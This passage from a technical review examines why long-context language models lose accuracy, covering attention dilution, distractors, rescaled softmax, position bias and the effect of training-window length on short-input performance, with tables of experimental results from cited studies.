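| Bank log | 9,560 | 1.0% | 0.04 | 8.4% | 0.25 |
| Code | 512 | 50.0% | 0.64 | 45.7% | 0.58 |
| Code | 2,050 | 21.6% | 0.38 | 41.6% | 0.51 |
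| Code | 7,450 | 17.2% | 0.26 | 28.0% | 0.42 |
| Code | 10,000 | 10.0% | 0.12 | 20.2% | 0.35 |

Written reasoning helped on short inputs but did little on long ones. Bansal and colleagues explain that each reasoning token draws on the input through the same attention mechanism, so it suffers the same dilution. If a head puts 2 per cent of its weight on the relevant line, that line makes up only 2 per cent of the weighted average the head passes on. But each new token has its own query, so if the reasoning produces words that closely match the relevant line, attention to that line can rise sharply. Reasoning is most useful after the model has found the evidence this way, because it can then copy the line out and work from the copy.

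### Updating the weights on the input

The researchers' remedy, *query-only test-time training*, adjusts only the weights that produce queries. The model first processes the input once and stores all the keys and values. For each update, it measures its next-token loss on a random span of 128 tokens and adjusts the query weights to reduce that loss. It answers the question after 32 updates. The stored keys and values stay valid, so the model does not have to process the input again. For Qwen3-4B, the updates took about 14 seconds, compared with 234 seconds to process 128,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues' test-time training model relies on its weights to retain information from older text, whereas this method keeps every earlier token available to attention.

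To show why the updates should help, Bansal and colleagues consider a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the weight on the relevant token. Its gradient with respect to the query is

(k_average − k_relevant) / √d

where k_average is the average key, weighted by attention. A step against this gradient moves the query towards the relevant key and away from the average, which increases the lead. The argument is incomplete because the method does not know which token is relevant. It trains on ordinary next-token loss over random spans, and only experiments can show whether this helps with a later question.

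The table gives average scores on two collections of long-context tasks, LongBench-v2 and ZeroScrolls.

| Model | Benchmark | Direct answer | Reasoning | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | LongBench-v2 | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | LongBench-v2 | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | LongBench-v2 | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | ZeroScrolls | 18.3 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | ZeroScrolls | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
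| Qwen3 8B | ZeroScrolls | 24.1 | 30.0 | 34.6 |

The paper's headline gains for the 4B model, 12.6 and 14.1 points, are over direct answering. The gains are 6.1 and 8.6 points over reasoning that used the same amount of compute, by the researchers' estimate. Summarization usually improved less than question answering. The researchers also tuned the update size separately for each dataset, which may have favoured their method.

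The updates kept more attention on the relevant tokens, as the dilution account predicts. But when the bank log grew from 512 to 2,536 tokens, attention to the relevant tokens after the updates hardly changed, while accuracy fell by half. Finding a faulty transfer means checking the arithmetic in many entries, and a longer log has more of them. Bansal and colleagues also argue that dilution matters more here than a shortage of suitable training data, but none of their comparisons varied the training data.

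### Distractors and neutral filler

A *distractor* is irrelevant text that resembles the answer, such as last year's figure when the question asks for this year's. Its keys match the query almost as well as the relevant keys do, so it gets far more attention weight than neutral filler. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that in the retrieval heads of Llama 3.1 8B, a token from a hard distractor added about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as one from an easy distractor. If hard distractors make up 10 per cent of the irrelevant text, they account for about 97 per cent of the competition. At 1 per cent, they would account for 77 per cent and make the total competition 4.4 times as large, which by the toy formula is equivalent to making an input of purely easy text 4.4 times as long.

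Accuracy shows the same contrast when input length is fixed. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) used 300 records, about 20,000 tokens. Accuracy was perfect when the other records were unrelated to the question and lower when they were easy to confuse with the answer. The experiment did not measure attention, so it cannot show that the confusable records lowered accuracy by drawing attention weight away from the answer. In *The Distracting Effect* (2025), strongly distracting passages lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points even though the correct passage was also in the prompt.

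*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) concludes that similar competitors cause most of the length-related loss in retrieval and that neutral text causes none. It also reports that blank space lowered scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, as it did in Du and colleagues' experiments. Blanks may therefore be a poor stand-in for neutral text. The two results also concern different tasks, and finding a passage is easier than solving a problem with it.

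A distractor can also do harm without taking attention from the evidence. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that a model can be 10 to 100 times as likely to produce a word if it appears in the prompt, even when the prompt has nothing to do with the question. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant text lowered the score of the right answer, but the damage levelled off at about 50 tokens, whereas damage from diluted attention would have kept growing.

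### Retrieval from a million tokens

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to find the document that answers a query. Each document had a random four-digit code, and the model had to write the code of the right one. They trained the model on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. For one layer, they measured how much of the attention output came from the right document and how often at least one of the 16 heads gave that document the highest score. For comparison, they also trained a *dense retriever*, which converts each document and the query into vectors and chooses the document closest to the query.

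| Documents | Right document's share of output | At least one head ranks it first | Model correct | Dense retriever correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 98% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 51% | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 33% | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.2% | 20.2% |

Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to dilution, since some heads still found the right document when the model as a whole did not. But dilution cannot change which document scores highest, and the right one ranked first less often as the set grew. It helps explain this that the number of hard distractors per query grew almost a hundredfold while the set grew twentyfold. The full set contains 24 hard distractors for each query. The smallest contains the right documents for all 400 queries plus 100 others chosen at random, which gives each query about 0.25 hard distractors on average.

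The dense retriever scores each document separately, so dilution across the collection cannot affect it, yet its accuracy also fell by 75 points. Most of the model's decline could therefore come from the difficulty of choosing among more documents. Gemini 3 Flash fell about as much as the dense retriever on the same test, from 95.0 to 16.2 per cent. Dilution is the more likely cause of the remaining gap at 10,000 documents, where the model scored 0.2 per cent and the dense retriever 20.2 per cent.

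### Rescaled softmax as a test

If dilution causes that gap, making the lead grow with the input should close it. The usual method multiplies every score by a constant *s* times the logarithm of the number of tokens. In the toy case, the weight becomes

w = n^(sΔ) / (n^(sΔ) + n − 1)

which does not shrink towards zero as long as sΔ is at least 1. Suppose *s* is chosen so that a lead of 8 is unchanged at 1,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens the lead becomes 13.6, and the weight is 0.87 instead of 0.02.

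Gollapudi and colleagues applied this idea using the number of documents instead of the number of tokens, which raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2 to about 17 per cent. Restricting later attention to the 256 documents that scored highest in an earlier layer raised it to 18.8 per cent, and combining the two changes gave about 20 per cent. Reducing the competition between documents therefore closed nearly all of the gap with the dense retriever, which scored 20.2 per cent. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which lets a head output less when nothing matches, raised accuracy only to 2.5 per cent.

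This is good evidence that dilution mattered in this small model. It also shows that a head does not need to put most of its weight on the right document, which received only 1.9 per cent of the layer's attention after rescaling, up from 0.18 per cent.

Logarithmic scaling goes back at least to *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), where it improved translation only when the model trained on short sentences and translated longer ones. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) trained language models with it from the start. Their loss fell faster, and they were better at retrieving information from long inputs. Models that switched to Scalable-Softmax during or after training gained some of the benefit.

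Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the best amount of rescaling depends on how many tokens score close to the highest one. Too little rescaling leaves the highest-scoring tokens hard to separate, and too much puts nearly all the weight on very few of them. *AdaRoPE* (2026) adds that attention heads differ in how much rescaling they need. A head that copies one fact benefits from sharper attention, but one that combines evidence from many places may not. Rescaling also cannot correct a wrong ranking. If a distractor outscores the answer by 1, multiplying both scores by 1.7 increases the distractor's lead to 1.7.

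### Failures that dilution does not explain

In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), rescaling did little for variable tracking, a harder task in which the model must follow a chain of assignments. At 16,000 tokens, it raised accuracy on this task only from 17 to 19 per cent, while accuracy in finding one needle among several similar ones rose from 92 to 98 per cent. Dilution may make each link in the chain harder to find, but it does not seem to be the main difficulty here, which may be carrying a result from one step to the next.

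Du and colleagues' experiments with masked filler are a clearer case, because accuracy fell even though masked tokens get no weight and so cannot dilute attention. Insufficient training on long distances could explain that drop, and it could also make dilution worse by reducing the relevant token's lead over competing tokens. When An and colleagues made distant tokens appear closer, retrieval improved even though the number of competing tokens stayed the same.

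### Position bias

The position of relevant tokens often matters too, which the dilution formula ignores. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin et al., 2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. Accuracy was usually highest when it came first or last, and lower when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, moving the passage could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. With 20 or 30 passages, the model's accuracy at the worst position was below the 56.1 per cent it achieved without any passages. A version with a context window four times as long had almost the same accuracy at each position.

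One proposed cause is the *causal mask*, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore influence the last one both directly and through every token in between. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, under certain conditions, a model with attention alone would concentrate all influence on the first token as layers are added. Real models also have *residual connections*, which add each layer's input to its output and so preserve each token's existing information.

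A four-token example shows how the two effects combine. Each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Where there is a residual connection, it contributes half of each layer's result. The table gives each token's share of influence on the last token.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
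| Two layers with residual connections | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out this model for any number of tokens and layers. An untrained Qwen2 model showed the predicted U-shape with or without its position encoding. The calculation gives an advantage at the end only to the very last token, whereas Liu and colleagues found one for a whole passage. Position encodings that favour recent tokens could extend the advantage to more tokens. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combine all three factors and closely match the influence of tokens in trained models. Both papers study how much tokens influence the model's output, not how accurate that output is, and Chowdhury does not claim that the bias cannot be overcome.

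*Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model with no causal mask, so its tokens can attend in both directions. The model answered perfectly at every position in inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. On longer inputs, accuracy was higher for text closer to the answer, but there was no advantage for text at the start. This fits the view that the causal mask favours early tokens, although each setting had only 30 samples.

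The bias has become weaker and less regular since 2023. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) found that models generally favoured recent text and often did better when a fact was in the middle than at the start. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, using 20 passages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. With 500 questions per language, chance could explain much of the two smaller gaps. DeepSeek-V4's gap was larger in Arabic, at 6.2 points. Scores varied less across positions when models wrote out their reasoning.

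These inputs were short, and the other passages were chosen at random. On longer inputs, three models from 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were still least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle. Training can reduce the effect. As Liang and colleagues extended Hunyuan-A13B's context to 64,000 tokens, its perplexity on answers hidden in the middle fell substantially. The bias may also matter less when many passages are misleading. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites evidence that it becomes marginal in practical search systems, where a favoured position can help a misleading passage as much as the right one.

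### Why average loss can keep falling

Most next tokens depend on nearby text, and a head that favours recent tokens is largely protected from dilution. For example, if ALiBi lowers each score by 1/64 per token of distance, all the earlier tokens together draw only as much weight as about 64 unpenalised tokens would, however long the input is. A nearby token with a lead of 8 would therefore keep about 98 per cent of the weight. A relevant token 10,000 positions back would have its score lowered by 156 and get almost no weight. Such a head can still predict most of a long text well, because most of the predictions depend on nearby tokens.

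Other heads must retrieve the distant text, but few predictions depend on them. If dilution cut the probability of every key token in Qiao and colleagues' government reports to about a seventh of its original value, the average loss would rise by only 0.028 nats. Slightly better predictions of other tokens could outweigh that increase.

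## Why training on longer windows can weaken performance on short inputs

Several experiments have found that models trained on longer windows do worse on short inputs. Diluted attention and too little training at long distances should not cause this, because a short question contains no distant text. One explanation is that long contexts are harder to learn from when data is limited. Another is that a model stores less in its weights when the context already supplies the information.

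### Two parts of the loss

Shi and colleagues split the loss of a model that sees the last *l* tokens into two parts:

H(P, Q_l) = H(P, P_l) + D_KL(P_l, Q_l)

P is the true distribution of the next token given all earlier text, P_l is the best possible prediction from the last *l* tokens, and Q_l is the trained model's prediction. The model's loss is the sum of two parts. The *Bayes risk* is the loss that remains even when the prediction is P_l. The *approximation loss* is the extra loss that arises because Q_l differs from P_l. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and is never negative.

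Suppose only two tokens can come next. The last 100 tokens favour neither, but earlier text favours one, which is correct 90 per cent of the time.

| Predictor | Bayes risk | Approximation loss | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, short context | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Ideal, long context | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Ignores the added text | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| Misreads the added text 30 per cent of the time, with equal confidence | 0.325 | 0.527 | 0.852 |

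The Bayes risk is the loss of an ideal predictor, so it cannot rise with *l*. The approximation loss rises in the third row even though the predictions are the same as with the short context. Total loss rises only if the approximation loss rises by more than the Bayes risk falls, as in the last row.

If two models answer the same 100-token question, the Bayes risk is the same for both. Any difference in loss must therefore come from how well each model learned to predict from short text.

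### Why the approximation loss might grow

To connect the Bayes risk to what happens inside a model, Shi and colleagues define *Intrinsic Entropy*, a measure of how much information the model's internal state carries. They cut at least 10,000 texts to the same length, record the final layer's vector at the last token of each, and estimate the entropy of these vectors. They assume that this entropy, S(P_l), rises with context towards a finite limit, and that

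H(P, P_l) = −k · S(P_l) + constant

On web text, the correlation between loss and measured entropy was −0.989 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.996 for Qwen3 8B. These correlations are consistent with the assumption but test it only weakly, because both quantities change steadily with context and then level off. The measurement also substitutes a real model's loss for the Bayes risk.

The argument about approximation loss starts from the idea that a model predicts a new case from similar training examples. If *D* examples are scattered through a space of *d* dimensions, the typical distance from one to its nearest neighbour shrinks roughly as D^(−1/d). Ten times as much data cuts that distance by 68 per cent in two dimensions but by only 11 per cent in 20. Shi and colleagues argue that longer contexts need more dimensions to represent, so the approximation loss falls more slowly as training data grows:

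approximation loss = constant + A(l) / D^α(l), where α falls as l grows

Their theorems give only an upper limit on this loss, so a higher limit for long contexts does not prove that the loss itself is higher.

If the approximation loss does keep rising, there is an *optimal context length*, where one more token adds as much approximation loss as it removes Bayes risk. Suppose the removable part of the Bayes risk is 16/√l, as in the first section's example, and each token adds *a* nats of approximation loss. The optimum is then

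l* = (8/a)^(2/3)

With *a* = 0.0000305, the best length is about 4,096 tokens. If more training data reduced *a* to an eighth of that value, the best length would be about 16,384 tokens. But if the approximation loss levelled off quickly enough, total loss could keep falling as length increased, and there would be no best length.

### Tests of the optimum

Shi and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models, with six layers instead of the usual 12, on 200 million to 750 million tokens of long web documents. They stopped each run when validation loss began to rise. Each amount of data had a context length that gave the lowest loss, and this length increased with the amount of data. These datasets are tiny by current standards; a trillion-token training run uses more than 1,300 times as much text as the largest.

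Their artificial task suggests that enough data can almost eliminate the problem. Each answer depends on two bits at fixed positions, so the researchers could calculate the Bayes risk exactly. Simple networks trained on limited data again had an optimal context length. But a small Transformer trained on 10 million examples came within 0.0005 nats of the Bayes risk at all nine reported context lengths, from 17 to 50 bits, and the gap did not grow with length.

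The researchers also varied how much text trained models could access. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about one paragraph, placed at random in about 16,000 tokens of other paragraphs, but could access only the most recent part of the input. Accuracy peaked at about 6,000 accessible tokens, even though this limit excluded the relevant paragraph more than half the time. When the researchers placed relevant paragraphs nearer the end more often, accuracy usually peaked with fewer accessible tokens.

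Most of the Qwen3 models tested on RULER, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did best with only part of the input visible when they answered questions about documents or picked out common or frequent words. On the common-words task, larger models peaked with more of the input visible. On variable tracking, however, accuracy kept improving as more of the input became visible. The weights did not change in these tests, so the drops in accuracy came from reading more text, not from training on it.

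### Training windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens

In the Project Gutenberg experiment described in the first section, Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the training window. They used only books of at least 65,536 tokens, so a longer window usually contained more of the same book. They trained each model for four passes over 2.5 billion tokens, with three to five copies from different random seeds.

The models were tested on three kinds of short-input tasks: next-token prediction on short passages, the SuperGLUE collection of language-understanding tasks, and closed-book multiple-choice questions, where the model sees only the question and the options. Accuracy on SuperGLUE and the closed-book questions peaked at a training window of about 2,048 tokens, while average loss on the passages was lowest near 8,192. Beyond those lengths, performance worsened as the window grew, at all four model sizes.

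The best window tended to be longer for tests with longer inputs:

| Test | Average length (tokens) | Best training window |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, news sentences | 28 | 512 |
| Closed-book questions | 65 | 2,048 |
| LAMBADA, story passages | 88 | 2,048 |
| SuperGLUE | 135 | 2,048 |
| WikiSPAN, Wikipedia passages | 504 | 8,192 |

The best window was 15 to 32 times the average input length in every case. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest this as a rough rule, but it is based on only five averages and windows that differ by factors of two. Still, the pattern implies that the peaks at 2,048 and 8,192 depend on the tests, and that longer test inputs would probably favour longer windows.

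The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the usual rotary position encoding with ALiBi, which favours nearby tokens. It also appeared when they took models trained on 512-token windows and extended them to each longer window with LongRoPE, which rescales positions. Both checks used the 259-million-parameter model.

### A control without long-range information

To test whether length itself caused the harm, the researchers repeated the experiment with *stitched* windows, each filled with 512-token pieces of different books separated by a special token. A 32,768-token window contained 64 unrelated pieces, so text more than 512 tokens back was no help. At every window length, loss stayed within 0.07 nats of its value at 512 tokens. Both the initial improvement and the later worsening disappeared.

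This rules out sequence length alone as the cause, as well as the repeated passes over the data, which both versions shared. The researchers conclude that the decline occurs only when the distant text is informative. However, stitching also changes how often the model practices predicting with little relevant text before it. A new text begins every 512 tokens in a stitched window, so the model gets this practice far more often than it does in a continuous window of 32,768 tokens. The researchers say they matched exposure to short prefixes, but they seem to have matched positions in the window, not the amount of relevant text.

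Stitching also keeps the text in each update varied. An update uses about a million tokens, enough to fill 2,048 windows of 512 tokens but only 32 windows of 32,768. A batch of stitched windows still contains about 2,048 separate pieces of text. Less varied updates could therefore explain some of the decline. The control also covered only the two smallest models and measured only loss, so it doesn't test what caused the falls in SuperGLUE and closed-book accuracy.

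### Information in the weights or in the context

Uzunoglu and colleagues call their explanation the *Information Abundance Paradox*. Suppose a book names a character's home town in one chapter and refers to it again 3,000 tokens later. A model with a 1,000-token window can predict the second mention only by storing the fact in its weights. A model with a 4,000-token window can copy it from the context, so training does less to store the fact in its weights. If that happens throughout training, the second model will have fewer stored facts to draw on when a question comes without the book.

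A fine-tuning experiment tested this more directly by varying how relevant the context was while keeping its size almost constant. The researchers fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight single-sentence documents written by a Gemini model. In one version all eight supported the right answer, and in another all eight came from a different subject. The table shows accuracy after training on the irrelevant documents first, then accuracy after training on the supporting ones.

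| Model | No context, before fine-tuning | No context | Supporting context | Conflicting context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 23.4 | 28.6 → 23.2 | 47.7 → 73.8 | 25.6 → 8.9 |
| 1.7B | 39.7 | 40.6 → 37.0 | 68.5 → 79.6 | 32.2 → 17.7 |
| 4B | 50.0 | 54.4 → 49.1 | 81.2 → 87.8 | 39.0 → 22.3 |
| 8B | 57.9 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 84.1 → 89.7 | 41.5 → 23.5 |
| 14B | 63.5 | 64.7 → 58.4 | 86.3 → 89.8 | 43.0 → 28.5 |

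Models trained with supporting documents made better use of them but did worse without them. They also more often followed documents that supported a wrong answer, which is unsurprising because their training had included no misleading documents. The drop without documents is better evidence that training with more context can weaken performance on short inputs. All five models scored slightly lower without documents than they had before fine-tuning, so they had not merely failed to learn new facts.

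The models might have done worse only because questions without documents were an unfamiliar format. To test this, the researchers put eight irrelevant documents in front of each question. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the score without context, so the unfamiliar format does not explain the drop.

This experiment used only about 200 tokens of context in total. It shows that helpful text can make a model less likely to store information, but not that a longer pretraining window has the same effect. Most of a novel is far less useful for predicting the next word than a document written to support the answer.

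Other measurements suggest where in the model the shift occurs. Many researchers associate stored facts with a Transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, while attention layers bring in information from the context. As training windows grew, updates to the feed-forward layers became smaller relative to updates to the attention layers at all four model sizes. In the three smallest Qwen3 models, training only the attention layers gave higher accuracy with supporting documents than training only the feed-forward layers, but 6 to 12 points lower accuracy with conflicting documents. Without documents, attention-only training was 2 to 3 points less accurate, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three models.

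Helpful context doesn't always have this effect. The researchers trained tiny models on four artificial tasks, varying the number of solved examples in the prompt. With more examples, the models came to depend on them for operations on bits and letters, but not for digit-by-digit arithmetic. On a cipher task, the models' behavior changed only slightly, at the longest prompt. The researchers argue that a model relies on the context when that is the easier way to reduce its loss, and learns the rule otherwise.

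### What the proof establishes

Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that longer contexts can reduce how much a model needs to store. They define

I_k(ρ) = the smallest possible I(W; τ) with average error at most ρ

Here *k* is the context length, W is the model's weights, and τ is the underlying task, or source of the data. I(W; τ) is the mutual information between them, which measures how much the weights reveal about the task. For a longer context *m*, the theorem states that

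I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

In the proof, any model that reaches the required accuracy with *k* tokens receives *m* tokens and discards the extra ones. Its weights and error stay the same, so the minimum for the longer context cannot be higher.

The theorem shows only what is possible, not what training produces. The two minimums may be equal, and a real model may store far more than the minimum. The model used in the proof stores exactly as much as before and does just as well on short inputs, so the theorem doesn't imply that a longer window must make performance worse. A longer window removes a reason to store information, but only experiments can show whether models then store less.

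### Lengthening the window during training

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SkyLadder*, found a similar decline on web pages. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens. Models with shorter windows did better on average across nine short benchmarks and had lower perplexity on 512-token inputs. Smaller models showed the same perplexity pattern, as did 120-million-parameter models without position encoding.

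There was no peak at an intermediate window, perhaps because web pages are much shorter than books. Beyond a certain length, a longer window mostly adds unrelated pages, which should help a model little. At every window length, models that could attend across pages had higher perplexity than models with a mask between pages, so the unrelated text seems to have done some harm. In the stitched-window control, by contrast, loss stayed flat. Shorter windows were still better with the mask, so unrelated text cannot explain the whole decline.

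The researchers' remedy is to start with a short window and lengthen it gradually:

w(t) = min(w_end, w_start + αt), rounded down to a whole number

The window starts at 32 tokens and grows by α tokens at each training step *t*. With α = 1/8, it reaches 8,192 tokens after about 65,000 of 100,000 steps. A mask limits what each token can attend to, so the order of the training text does not change.

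The table compares schedules for one-billion-parameter models with a final window of 32,768 tokens. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, and the scores are average accuracy.

| Schedule | Short benchmarks | Long benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Full window throughout | 50.7 | 9.7 |
| Steady growth | 54.3 | 13.5 |
| Fast growth, then slower | 54.2 | 14.2 |
| Slow growth, then faster | 54.7 | 11.5 |
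| 4,096 tokens, then a sudden switch | 52.9 | 2.7 |

Growing the window gradually gave better results than using the full window on both kinds of benchmark. The sudden switch resembles ordinary context extension, but it used the full window only for the last 3 billion tokens, so its poor long-context score may be due as much to too little training at that length as to the abrupt change.

A model trained with a growing window also spends more time on short contexts, which might explain its better short-input scores. *SkyLadder* tested this by reversing the growth phase, so that the window shrank before a final period at 8,192 tokens. The reversed schedule scored 52.6 on short benchmarks, almost the same as the 52.5 for a constant window, while the growing window scored 55.2. So the order of the lengths mattered, not just how often each occurred. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that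 models learn short-range patterns first.

Growing the window gradually can help a model both remember facts and use the text it receives, at least when that text is fairly short. In another comparison, with an 8,192-token window, gradual growth raised accuracy on factual questions without documents from 9.0 to 13.2 per cent. It also raised average scores on reading comprehension, where the passages are supplied, from 25.5 to 30.2. The average on long benchmarks fell slightly, from 15.3 to 14.3.

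### How far the results reach

The largest models in these experiments were small by current standards, at 750 million parameters in the book experiment and 3 billion in *SkyLadder*. Within that range, larger models still had the problem. The benefit of a growing window on short benchmarks rose from 1.1 points for a 120-million-parameter model to 3.5 points for the largest. The amount of data may matter more than model size. Shi and colleagues' account predicts that the best window grows with the amount of training text, but Uzunoglu and colleagues trained every model on the same 2.5 billion tokens, so they did not test this.

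They also used only books, while their tests included science questions and Wikipedia passages. The web-page results make it less likely that the decline is specific to old books. The decline also appeared in Python code. A model trained with an 8,192-token window solved 22.0 per cent of HumanEval's short programming exercises on its first attempt, while one trained with a 32,768-token window solved 17.7 per cent.

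Both studies compared window lengths using the same number of training tokens, so models with longer windows used more computation. In the book experiment, training the 750-million-parameter model took 35.9 GPU hours with a 512-token window and 118.1 with a 32,768-token window. If both had trained for the same number of GPU hours, the longer-window model would have trained on less than a third as much text as the 512-token model and would probably have performed even worse.

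The book experiment tested only short inputs, so it shows that training on long windows weakened performance on those inputs but not whether better performance on long documents makes up for it. A developer who needs a model to read whole contracts may reasonably accept slightly worse performance on short questions.

### Phi-3 and OLMo 3

Uzunoglu and colleagues begin their paper by comparing short- and long-window versions of larger, released models. They used Microsoft's Phi-3 with windows of 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, at 3.8 and 14 billion parameters, and Ai2's OLMo 3 with windows of 8,000 and 65,000 tokens, at 7 and 32 billion. The tests were closed-book questions, MMLU, and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), with and without solved examples in the prompt. The long-window version was significantly worse in 20 of the 23 comparisons they tested for significance, and better in a 24th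 that they did not test for significance.

The researchers argue that data quality alone cannot explain the gap, since the long-window versions had trained on more data. But more training can also weaken a model if the new text differs from the old. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the extension used 50 billion extra tokens for the smaller OLMo 3 model and 100 billion for the larger. The mixture was 34 per cent long documents, drawn from scientific PDFs and partly synthetic, and 66 per cent shorter text. The Phi-3 models went through LongRoPE extension and further post-training. In both families, the training data, the number of updates and the window changed together.

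The choice of fine-tuning data can noticeably change performance on short inputs. *LongForge* (2026), which presents a method for building long-context instruction data, compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B that differ only in their fine-tuning data. On nine short benchmarks, the version trained on an existing dataset called LongAlign averaged 59.9, while a version trained on one of the new mixtures averaged 64.5.

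A model may also forget skills that the new data does not use, or its internal representations may drift as training continues. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes weaker performance on short text to these two effects. Changes to position encoding are another possible cause. Wu and colleagues found that position interpolation made nearby digits harder to tell apart, even in short inputs. LongRoPE also rescales positions, but in the small book-trained models it gave nearly the same results as the ordinary encoding.

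The scores don't clearly indicate a loss of stored knowledge either. With solved examples in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 declined most clearly on BBH's reasoning tasks, but its two versions did not differ significantly on closed-book questions. If training on the longer window had mainly reduced the model's stored knowledge, scores on closed-book questions should have fallen most.

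The harm can also be small. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) reports that further training on only long inputs lowered the average score on short tasks from 66.5 to 65.5 for a model that reads both images and text. Making 20 per cent of the data short restored the original score but lowered accuracy on long documents from 57.7 to 55.6. To isolate the effect of the window in models such as Phi-3 and OLMo 3, developers would have to train another version on the same extra text, cut into short pieces.
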